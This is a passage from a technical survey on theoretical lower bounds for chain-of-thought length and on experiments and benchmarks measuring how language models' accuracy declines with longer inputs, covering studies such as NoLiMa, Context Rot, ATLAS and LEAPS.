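In another idealised model, parity needs no chain of thought. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, which limits how much information can move through a transformer while it produces one token. When the input is cut into a beginning and an end, the model has access to the whole end, but only to two things from the beginning: a summary of *a* bits, which cannot depend on the end, and *b* individual tokens selected by attention. Computation on either side of the cut is unlimited. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for every input length and every cut.

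Parity is easy by this definition because the summary needs only one bit, the parity of the beginning. Majority, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, is hard because the summary must include a count, and the count takes more bits as the input grows. A TC⁰ circuit can solve both without a chain of thought. The number of steps a task requires therefore depends on how one simplifies the transformer.

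For parity, the hard-attention model seems closer to how transformers behave in practice. One of Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformers solves parity in one pass, but trained transformers struggle with it on long strings. Amiri and colleagues point to a proposed explanation that, because flipping any bit flips the answer, the right weights must be set so precisely that training rarely finds them.

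Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the chain of thought must have a length at least on the order of n, the input length, for majority, reachability in directed graphs, and a task called Match3, which asks whether two earlier numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of some m. In their proof, the model has access to the beginning of the input only through an a-bit summary and b tokens picked from it. If there are more than 2^a possible beginnings, two must share a summary, and decoy tokens ensure that the b picked tokens don't distinguish them either. The model then writes the same chain for two inputs with different right answers and gets one of them wrong. These tasks have room for enough decoys to repeat this at every step until the chain's length is on the order of n.

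The original BAPO had a loophole. If the model first copies out its input, one side of any cut contains the whole problem, and unlimited computation can solve it there. This means n + 1 tokens would be enough even for problems that no computer can solve. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore required the summary to obey the limits on information flow. The lower bounds hold with or without this rule, but the upper bounds for BAPO in the table assume it. All table entries omit constant factors.

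| Task | Idealised model | Steps needed | Steps known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | Hard attention | n | n |
| Product of two n-digit numbers | Hard attention | n | n log n |
| Median of n numbers | Hard attention | n | n |
| Reachability without cycles | Hard attention | edges × log(nodes) | edges × log(nodes) |
| Majority of n bits | BAPO | n | n log n |
| Match3 on n numbers | BAPO | n | n |
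| Reachability | BAPO | edges | nodes² |

Some hard tasks need a chain of thought shorter than their input. In pointer chasing, each entry of a list gives the position of the next entry to look up. Following 20 pointers takes about 20 tokens, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million.

Tomlinson and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the three hard tasks at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 instances per size. With reasoning off or at its minimum, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its token count rose roughly in line with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and Match3 at size 101, or more than 80 per item, but got only about 75% of the larger majority problems right. On easy tasks such as finding a maximum, token counts were far lower and often levelled off.

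Linear growth alone is weak evidence for the bound, because a model that wasted a fixed number of tokens on every item would show it too. Restricting the chain is a better test. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and had it reason in its visible answer within a word limit. Limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 words gave near-perfect results on Match3 and reachability at size 101. There seems to be a minimum length, and the model's own reasoning was well above it. On majority, GPT-5.2 often refused to count one item at a time or jumped to a wrong total, so a model won't necessarily write a short, reliable chain even when one exists.

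### Required steps and overhead

Hellerstein (2026), in *On the Complexity of Determinations*, proposes dividing the length of a chain of thought into three parts. The task itself requires some steps because each calculation needs the result of an earlier one, and others because each choice restricts the next, even if many final answers would be acceptable. The rest is what he calls architectural overhead, tokens spent on summarizing the context, backtracking and rederiving results.

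His example of dependent choices is a sequence in which each item must be compatible with the one before. Looking up the compatible options takes no effort once the previous item is known. Suppose each position has ten options, of which two fit. A system that makes ten choices without knowing the previous item each time has to guess, and needs on the order of 5^10, or about 10 million, parallel drafts for a good chance that one works. Parity involves no such choices because it has only one right answer.

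Only overhead counts as waste, because cutting a required step doesn't remove its work. The work moves into another step that may be unable to do it, or into a huge number of parallel attempts. Cutting overhead leaves the required steps with everything they need. Hellerstein suggests that overhead also explains why longer chains sometimes make answers worse, because the extra tokens add chances for error without advancing the task. He did not test this, and he describes the split between required steps and overhead as "not a theorem about any specific transformer architecture". How much overhead real chains contain has to be measured.

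Overhead in this sense can still be useful, partly because it can make the model more reliable. The proofs assume a network that makes no errors, but if a model errs on one step in a thousand, only 37% of its thousand-step chains are free of errors, so counting a second time may be worth the extra steps.

Another reason is that models have to keep track of their position. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied which chains a transformer can learn on short inputs and extend reliably to longer ones. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, such chains can solve only problems in TC⁰. A transformer may therefore be able to express a solution but not learn a version that works on longer inputs. In their idealised account of learning, this barrier disappears if the chain gives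 each position its own label and records changes of value. The parity chain would then contain something like "position 3: changed to 0" instead of "0". The label contains no information about parity, but labels of this kind helped both small trained transformers and existing models such as Llama-3.3-70B.

### Tools and other gaps in the proofs

Real attention is neither perfectly hard nor limited to a fixed number of bits, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also assume idealised attention and a modified normalization step. The lower bounds on chain length concern the worst input of each size, so typical inputs may need shorter chains. He et al. give average-case results, but for models that don't use a chain of thought. The bounds also omit constant factors, so a chain "on the order of n" could mean three tokens per bit or one token per hundred bits, a 300-fold difference in the number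 of tokens a user pays for.

The largest omission from these bounds is tool use. Amiri and colleagues and Tomlinson and colleagues both acknowledge that their bounds do not cover a model that can hand work to other software. Finding the parity of 100,000 bits by writing a running total takes at least 38 minutes at 44 tokens a second, the top speed that Singh calculated for Llama-3-70B with a long context. A one-line program does it in a fraction of a second, and the program is the same length for eight bits as for a million.

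The saving depends on where the data are. A program can read the bits directly from a file, but if they are only in the prompt, the model may have to copy them into the program first, which again takes on the order of n tokens. Tools also help less when each step needs the model's own judgement, as in following an argument through a long contract, because the model cannot easily write a program to make those judgements.

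## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the task the same

A model that miscounts the 1s in a long string may fail because the input is long or because a longer string takes more steps to count. To isolate the effect of length, experimenters take a question that a model can answer from a short text, add irrelevant text, and ask again. The question, the evidence and the right answer stay the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from the added text.

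But adding text changes more than the length. The table lists the main confounds, which are other changes that could explain or hide a drop in performance.

| Confound | Effect on the result | Way to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the evidence | The evidence may end up in a place the model handles badly, or far from the question | Move the evidence while the length stays fixed, or keep it next to the question |
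| Word overlap between question and evidence | The model can find the evidence by matching words, which hides weaknesses | Phrase the question in different words |
| Distracting content | The added text may contain plausible wrong answers | Pad with unrelated text or blank space, or hide the padding from attention |
| Failure to find the evidence | The model may reason well but from the wrong passage | Check that the model can recite the evidence |
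| Length of the answer | A longer answer gives more chances for error | Ask for a short answer at every length |

### Position

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of how the position of relevant information in the input affects a model's performance. The researchers gave models 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and they moved it through the list without changing the other passages.

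Models answered most accurately when the passage containing the answer came first or last in the input, and least accurately when it was somewhere in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to answer from memory. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the right one in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages. These inputs were only a few thousand tokens long. Versions of the same models with larger context windows had almost the same accuracy at each position on inputs that fitted both windows.

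In a second test, without natural language, the models received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window got only 45.6% right when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. Its score rose to 100% when the researchers wrote the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so when the request comes only at the end, the model processes the whole list without information about which pair it will need. The same change had little effect on scores for the Wikipedia questions.

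The transformer design alone doesn't explain the U-shaped curve. MPT-30B uses ALiBi, the encoding that penalizes distance, and still did well when the answer came first. Among the Llama-2 models, the smallest did better only when the answer was at the end of the input, while the two larger ones did better when it was at either end. Some evidence suggests that the curve arises because tokens attend only backwards. Flan-UL2, an older design in which input tokens attend in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points between its best and worst positions, although it also showed a U-shaped curve on inputs longer than those in its training.

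The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The wrong passages were the ones that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question, so each extra passage added a plausible wrong answer as well as more tokens. The position effect may also have faded since then. In 2025, Chroma tested 18 models with a fact placed at 11 different positions and found no notable differences between positions.

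### Word overlap

Chroma's experiment was a needle test, in which the model must find a fact (the "needle") hidden in a long text. In the usual versions, the question uses nearly the same words as the fact. Attention is good at matching words, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can find anything less obvious.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed the overlap in wording between the question and the needle. One needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The only link is that the museum is in Helsinki. They tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. All did well on short inputs, but at 32,000 tokens 11 had fallen below half of their short-input score. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Reasoning models such as o1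 also dropped steeply on the hardest items.

Further tests supported the explanation. Questions that shared words with the needle stayed easy in long inputs, and an irrelevant sentence that repeated a word from the question made the task harder. In another test, the researchers kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened only the text before it. Accuracy on the harder questions still fell, so the needle's distance from the question could not be the only cause.

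*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost more than half of its score on NoLiMa as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, falling from 36.7% to 17.2%. Over the same range, it lost about a tenth of its score on a more conventional test, in which the model answers questions from a set of documents, falling from 86.4% to 77.0%. The tests differ in other ways too, so word overlap may not account for all of the difference.

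By Chroma's count, 72.4% of NoLiMa's needle-question pairs require outside knowledge. The same models answered the same questions on short inputs, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop on long ones. But NoLiMa tests finding the needle and making the inference together, so a low score doesn't show which one the model failed at.

### Distractors and repeated words

Chroma's *Context Rot* varied how similar the needle was in meaning to the question. The team wrote eight needles for each question, and the similarity scores across all of them ranged from about 0.45 to 0.83, where 1 means practically identical. On short inputs, the stronger models handled all of the needles. As the inputs grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar ones.

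Chroma then planted wrong answers, called distractors, in the input. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The needle contained the correct answer, which was to write every week, while a distractor attributed different advice to a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the input got longer. GPT models often gave a distractor as the answer with full confidence, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer. The score counts both as failures, but a user would probably mind a wrong answer much more.

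The softmax formula predicts that near-matches will take weight from the right token, which fits these results. The formula has a harder time explaining Chroma's finding that all 18 models did better when the sentences of the background text were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. This finding means that the number of tokens is not the only thing that matters. Chroma did not look inside the models and offers no firm explanation.

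In the simplest task, the models had to copy a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. All models got worse as the text grew. Gemini models began to insert unrelated strings at around 500 to 750 words. Qwen3-8B, asked to copy 5,000 words that were nearly all "golden", instead wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

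In this task, the answer gets longer as the input does. Chroma scored each copy by the number of edits needed to correct it, divided by the length, so a constant error rate per word would not change the score. But a model that falls into a loop or stops early gets everything after that point wrong, and a longer text gives more chances for this to happen. Part of the decline may therefore come from writing long outputs rather than from reading long inputs.

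Chroma has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a database that software uses to select relevant passages for a prompt, and such a product is worth more if long prompts are unreliable. The company published its code, though, and NoLiMa had already found similar declines independently. Chroma also expects performance to decline even more in real applications than on its simple tasks, but it did not test this, so that claim calls for more caution.

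### Evidence that the model can recite

All the results so far could be explained if long inputs only make evidence harder to find, and a model that finds it reasons as well as it would with a short input. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by making the evidence as easy to find as they could. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence in one block at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the gap with essays by the investor Paul Graham.

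The experiments used four tasks. Three are standard tests: GSM8K (school-level math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (writing short programs). In the fourth, VarSum, the model is given the values of 50 variables and has to add up three of them.

In separate runs, the researchers asked each model to recite the evidence and the question, and any deviation from the original text counted as a failure. With the problems padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on MMLU fell by 24.2 points. On VarSum, accuracy and recitation diverged at much shorter lengths. By about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy had fallen 59 points from a baseline of 96%, while its recitation score had fallen 8 points. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell 44 points from a baseline of 68%, and its recitation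 score fell 2 points.

The model recited the text and solved the problem in separate runs. The recitation check therefore rules out an inability to find the evidence, but the model may still fail to look it up while solving the problem. In one such failure from the paper, the problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly writes that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it concludes that it cannot find x3 because it does not have the value of x2.

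In a second version of the experiment, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space to minimize distraction. The two open models, Llama and Mistral, generally did better than with essays, but at 30,000 blank tokens their accuracy still fell by at least 7 points on every task, and Llama's fell by 48 on VarSum. The researchers then moved the evidence directly before the question, so that the distance between them no longer grew with the input. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

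The paper also tested three closed models with blank space, and most of their losses were much smaller. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o still scored 100% on VarSum and lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The exception was Claude, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to choose an option at all, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper also prints identical figures for Claude on VarSum and HumanEval, which looks like a copying error.

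The abstract gives drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models, but that range seems to describe only the essay padding, which the researchers used on the two open models. With blank space, the smallest drop for those two was about 7 points, and GPT-4o had no drop on one task.

### What masking rules out

In the last version, Du and colleagues masked the padding for the two open models, which means that attention gives it a weight of exactly zero. The model then attends only to the evidence and the question, as it would on a short input, but the two are up to 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy still fell on every task:

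| Model and task | No padding | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64.5% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 53.8% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |

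Distraction cannot explain these drops, because the padding cannot influence the output. Attention dilution is the one effect that mathematicians have proved must occur on long inputs, but it cannot explain the drops either, because the softmax denominator sums over the same tokens as on the short input, however long the gap is.

The remaining explanation is the distance between the question and the evidence. Both models use RoPE, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are, so moving the question 30,000 positions away changes its scores with every token of the evidence. Du and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that attributes such losses to models' uneven exposure to different distances during training. If that is right, better training could remove the weakness.

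It also means that the title is slightly too strong. If the masked padding came before both the evidence and the question, all distances between visible tokens would be the same as in the short input, and a model with RoPE would compute the same answer, apart from rounding. Length can harm such a model only through the distances between the tokens it uses or through the attention it pays to the padding. The masked gap can still cause harm in the first way, and the blank space in front of the evidence can still cause harm in the second.

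Masking may also overstate the harm from long inputs, because some of the damage probably comes from how unfamiliar the masked input is. Ordinary training text has no gaps of 30,000 positions without a visible token, so models aren't trained on them. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked padding and only 19.4 with blank space, although masking was supposed to be the gentler condition.

### Reciting before solving

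If length does harm even when a model can find the evidence, a shorter input should help. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence, then gave it only that recitation and the question in a fresh prompt. For Mistral on GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essay padding, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The loss from padding shrank from 35 points to under 10. Reciting also added 5.6 points without padding, so some of the gain comes from restating the problem.

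GPT-4o gained much less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established long-context benchmark. On the harder task, its accuracy without the remedy fell from 71.2% at 4,000 tokens to 63.2% at 128,000. With the remedy, it fell almost as much, from 73.2% to 65.4%. This is probably because the model must still find the evidence among 128,000 tokens in the first step. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on accurate retrieval, which many real tasks don't allow.

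Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tried a lighter version of the idea by having models cite the line numbers of their evidence along with the answer. On a test derived from NoLiMa, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. GPT-4o did considerably worse when it had to cite.

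### Newer models

The masking experiment gives the cleanest causal evidence, but it used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2024 that have long been superseded. Repeating it on the leading closed models would require control over their attention, which outsiders don't have. Padding experiments don't require that control, and Banerjee and colleagues ran two with somewhat newer models.

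The first experiment used four NoLiMa needles about diets. One says that a character has been vegan for years. A one-step question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and a two-step question asks who cannot eat brandade, which the model has to recognize as a fish dish. Inputs ranged from 10,000 to a million characters (up to roughly 240,000 tokens), with 16 trials at each of 15 lengths. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 240 one-step questions correctly. On the two-step questions, GPT-5 made five errors, all on inputs of 600,000 characters or more, which suggests a small remaining effect of length. Gemini 3 Flash made more errors, but they did not become more frequent with length. Even on one-step questions, the open model GLM-5.2 fell from 100% on the shortest inputs to 50% on the longest.

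These four needles seem easier than NoLiMa as a whole. GPT-4o answered 88% of the two-step questions correctly at both 10,000 and 500,000 characters (about 120,000 tokens), but on the full benchmark its score had dropped to 69.7% by 32,000 tokens. GPT-5's near-perfect scores therefore don't show that it would do as well on all of NoLiMa.

In the second experiment, the model had to combine two facts, for example that a company launched a certain smart wearable and that the company is based in Mumbai. The researchers chose padding that could not be confused with either fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length up to a million characters, so any harm from the added length was too small to measure on this task. But both experiments test whether a model can find one or two facts and draw a short inference. Llama's largest losses in the masking experiment came on different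 tasks, namely arithmetic over a list of variables and writing code.

### Padding and real documents

Because these experiments keep the question and evidence fixed, they can show that added length causes errors. They can't give a general figure for how many, because the number depends heavily on the model and the task. Adding 30,000 blank tokens lowered Claude's score by 68 points on one test and raised Gemini's score on another. People also don't usually pad their prompts with blank space, so the effect may differ in ordinary use.

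Chroma ran a test closer to ordinary use, with 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All models did better with the short version, and turning on reasoning narrowed the gap for some but did not close it. But the short version was possible only because people had already marked the relevant parts. A real assistant has to find them by reading everything or by searching, and a search can miss something.

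In practice, people usually add text to a prompt because it might be useful. Liu, Lin and colleagues measured the net effect in one such case, where a search system supplied the passages and the answer might not be among them. Going from 20 passages to 50 made the answer more likely to be included. Accuracy rose by only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, but this means that even models that used long inputs badly did slightly better with more text. Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the task the same cannot measure how much length reduces accuracy in a contract dispute whose evidence is spread over 100,000 tokens of correspondence, because no short version contains the same evidence.

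## Benchmark results for current models from 8,000 to a million tokens

Benchmarks are closer than padding experiments to what people use long inputs for, such as comparing hundreds of documents or working on a codebase that keeps changing. Researchers have also run them on much newer models than the two in the masking experiment. But the task usually gets harder as the input gets longer, so a lower score on a longer input may come from the length, the harder task or both.

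### Scoring a whole length curve

In May 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University published a broad survey of this kind. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models, none of them Meituan's own, on 6,438 problems. The problems cover eight abilities:

| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Pick out the right one of eight similar items |
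| Aggregation | Combine facts scattered across the input |
| Multi-step reasoning | Follow connections through a large graph |
| Question answering | Name the passages that answer a question |
| In-context learning | Classify a new item from many labelled examples |
| Code | Answer questions about a software repository or fix a fault in it |
| Memory | Recall details from a long history with an assistant |
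| Holistic assessment | Answer realistic questions about long documents |

For the first seven, the researchers measured scores at lengths that double from 8,000 tokens to a million, except that code starts at 32,000. They then joined the scores with straight lines and took the average height of the resulting curve. If sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, and the lengths run from ℓ₀ to ℓₙ, this is

average = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

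They calculated it once up to 128,000 tokens and once up to a million. Because each tested length is double the one before, the stretch from 512,000 to a million makes up half of the longer curve, and the scores at the three longest lengths carry 82% of the weight in its average.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three group scores: the first three abilities in the table, the next four, and the holistic assessment. A harmonic mean is closer to the lowest score than an ordinary average is. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2, 64.0 and 71.7 in the three groups over the range up to a million tokens, for an overall score of 70.5.

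Raising the maximum input length from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the models' overall scores by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score up to a million. Seven models moved by two or more places in the ranking, including GPT-5.2, which fell from fourth to eighth.

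The 24.3% compares two averages that both include short inputs, so it is not the drop between an input of 128,000 tokens and one of a million. It also understates the effect of length, because a third of the formula is the holistic assessment, whose documents keep their original lengths, and that third is the same in both scores. Without it, the average loss on the leaderboards is about 32% for both the three basic abilities and the four applications. For Claude Opus 4.6, the losses are 13% and 12%, respectively.

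### Losses by ability

Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering. When the range of input lengths was extended to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 and its question-answering score fell from 74.9 to 30.5. It still scored 98.0 on in-context learning. GLM-5's question-answering score fell by 80.6%, while its in-context learning score did not fall. Most models' scores on code fell only slightly.

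Part of this pattern probably comes from how forgiving each test is. In the question-answering test, a model normally gets no credit if it misses even one relevant passage. In the classification test, a model that overlooks a few hundred labelled examples still has thousands of others. Many of the code questions are multiple-choice, so a model that guesses will get some right at any length.

A model's performance on basic abilities with short inputs is also a poor guide to its performance on applications. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the three basic abilities up to 128,000 tokens but sixth on the applications, while GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic abilities and 12th on the applications. Huang and colleagues found that scores in one group explain only 61% of the variation in the other.

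### Inputs larger than the window

Some of these losses do not reflect how well a model uses a long input, because the testing software cut out the middle of any input that exceeded the model's context window. This could produce the same pattern across abilities, since the cut may remove the one passage that a question is about but leaves plenty of labelled examples.

Huang and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 as examples of sudden drops that mix the two causes. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 66.4 to 54.4 and GLM-4.7's from 30.1 to 7.0. The largest loss in the range, 60.5%, is therefore partly due to GLM-4.7's window size. DeepSeek V3.1 is affected too, since its window is smaller than 200,000 tokens. The paper doesn't list the window sizes of the 26 models, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5.2's drop has the same cause.

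The models that declined gradually, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, lost 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens. Their scores give a better idea of the effect of length itself than the other models' results.

Accuracy can still drop sharply when the input fits within a model's context window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested models only at lengths they natively support. GLM-4.7 answered 83.2% of the questions correctly at 128,000 tokens and 57.1% at 200,000.

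### Advertised and usable length

Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, published his study in March 2026. He filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it, so he knew the right answer to every question and didn't need another model to grade the replies. Some questions require a fact from one document, others require combining several, and the rest are about things the documents don't contain, so any specific answer to those is made up.

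Roig tested 35 open-weight models with inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 also with 128,000, and 11 with 200,000. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, scores fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM-4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the only model that improved was a very small one that got most questions wrong at both lengths. These figures are somewhat favourable because Roig ran every model at four randomness settings and reported the best result.

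The effective context length these numbers imply depends on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. If a model must keep at least 90% of the accuracy it had at 32,000 tokens, 7 of the 26 models have an effective length of 128,000 tokens or more on this task. None of the 11 reaches 200,000, although all 11 support inputs of that size. Qwen3 Next came closest, keeping 88%. GLM-4.6 fell from 93.3% at 32,000 tokens to 37.7% at 200,000, below the score of the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B at 32,000.

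Newer models were not always better at this. MiniMax M2.1 scored slightly higher than its predecessor M2 at 32,000 tokens (96.0% against 95.3%) but lower at 128,000 (85.6% against 89.3%).

Lengthening the input from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens also made 19 of the 26 models invent answers more often. The rate for the most reliable model, GLM-4.5, rose from 1.2% to 3.2% at its best settings. At 200,000 tokens, every model that Roig tested invented answers to more than 10% of the questions about things missing from the input, and GLM-4.6 did so for about 70%.

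Roig attributes much of the lost accuracy to such inventions, but his figures suggest that they play a smaller part in most models. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B lost 26 points of accuracy, while its rate of invention rose by only 4 points. Judging by the scores, about a third of the questions tested for inventions, so inventions account for between 1 and 2 of the 26 points.

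Scores fell much faster on questions that combine several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document and from 93.1% to 60.7% on those that combine several. Longer inputs contain more documents, which also made the multi-document questions harder, and the study cannot separate this added difficulty from the effect of length. It also covers only open models, many of them from 2024 and 2025.

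### Tracking changes and learning patterns

In October 2026, researchers at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street published *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for two abilities that needle tests miss. Six tasks test state tracking, in which the model has to keep up with something that changes many times. Another six test pattern learning, in which it has to infer a pattern from many observations and predict the next case.

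One state-tracking task is a large version of the cup game. There are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the input is a long list of swaps. The model must then report where the balls on one table are. Other tasks involve piles of coins, a market's open buy and sell orders, and repeatedly edited files from real software projects. The pattern-learning tasks include predicting a particular chess player's next move from that player's earlier games, and forecasting world events from news articles.

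Yen and colleagues compared these tasks with recall, where the answer is a fact stated in the input. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, recall scores stayed fairly steady in the better open models, with Gemma 4 31B going from 100% to 99.1%. Older or smaller models often failed at the longest inputs. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell from 99.9% to 37.8%.

Performance on state tracking declined steadily as inputs grew. The table shows how many standard deviations each model scored above or below the average over all models and lengths. The baseline is a simple guess, such as naming a random cup.

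| | Tracking, 8,000 tokens | Tracking, 64,000 | Tracking, 128,000 | Patterns, 8,000 | Patterns, 64,000 | Patterns, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.35 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Simple guess | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

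Yen and colleagues report that performance on pattern learning first rises with input length and then falls, although longer inputs should make the task easier by providing more observations to learn from. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B show this rise and fall in the table, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score was already falling by 64,000 tokens. Few models clearly benefited from the extra observations.

The researchers also ran the leading closed models at 512,000 tokens. These models scored almost perfectly on recall. On the cup, coin and market-order tasks, they often did no better than a simple guess, and sometimes did worse. Each task had only 50 problems, and the models ran at medium reasoning effort, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also told the models not to rely on code, which would have made the cup game easy.

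Two variations of the tasks suggest what goes wrong. In the coin task, most steps normally add or remove one coin. When the researchers made most steps swaps between piles, the scores of the four models they tested fell by as much as half on short inputs. Swaps have to be processed in sequence, whereas additions can be totaled in any sequence. In the other variation, the researchers listed the market orders from last to first. Scores mostly changed by less than three points, which suggests that these models were not working through the orders one by one in either version.

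### Reasoning models on long inputs

Some reasoning models did worse in these tests than their base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason. This happened even on state tracking, although a model that writes out each change could in principle track the state over any length. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.97 on state tracking, on the table's scale, and its base model scored 0.46. At 128,000 tokens, the reasoning version scored −0.93 and the base model −0.20. On pattern learning, the reasoning version scored lower than the base model at every length.

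The main reason seems to be the limit on reasoning, which Yen and colleagues set at about 16,000 tokens. Many responses, especially from the Qwen models, ended before reaching an answer. At 128,000 tokens, the input and the reasoning together also exceeded many models' context windows, which Yen and colleagues say pushed some scores close to zero. But doubling the reasoning limit to 32,000 tokens brought no further improvement.

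Many of the models ran out of tokens because they stepped through every operation. If one swap takes about a dozen tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens contains roughly 10,000 swaps, and a full record of them will not fit into 16,000 tokens. But only one swap in a hundred concerns the table in the question. A model that can pick out those hundred swaps could write them down in perhaps 2,000 tokens, so most of what these models wrote was overhead, in the sense used for chains of thought.

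In other cases the reasoning was short and wrong. For example, GPT-OSS-120B had to predict a market movement from a list of numbers. It found that the answer matched the last number in two examples, treated this as the rule and ignored the rest of the input.

Huang and colleagues, who used each developer's recommended settings, found the opposite tendency. Of their 15 reasoning models, 11 lost less than 25% when the range grew to a million tokens, while losses among the others ran from 19.8% to 60.5%. They caution that this is only a correlation, and the reasoning models in their list include most of the strongest and newest ones. Three models appear in both versions, which makes for a fairer comparison:

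| Model | Score to 128,000 / to a million, with reasoning | Loss | Score to 128,000 / to a million, without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.0 / 54.4 | 23% | 63.1 / 50.6 | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.3 / 47.1 | 27% | 60.1 / 40.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3 / 44.3 | 31% | 49.5 / 37.3 | 25% |

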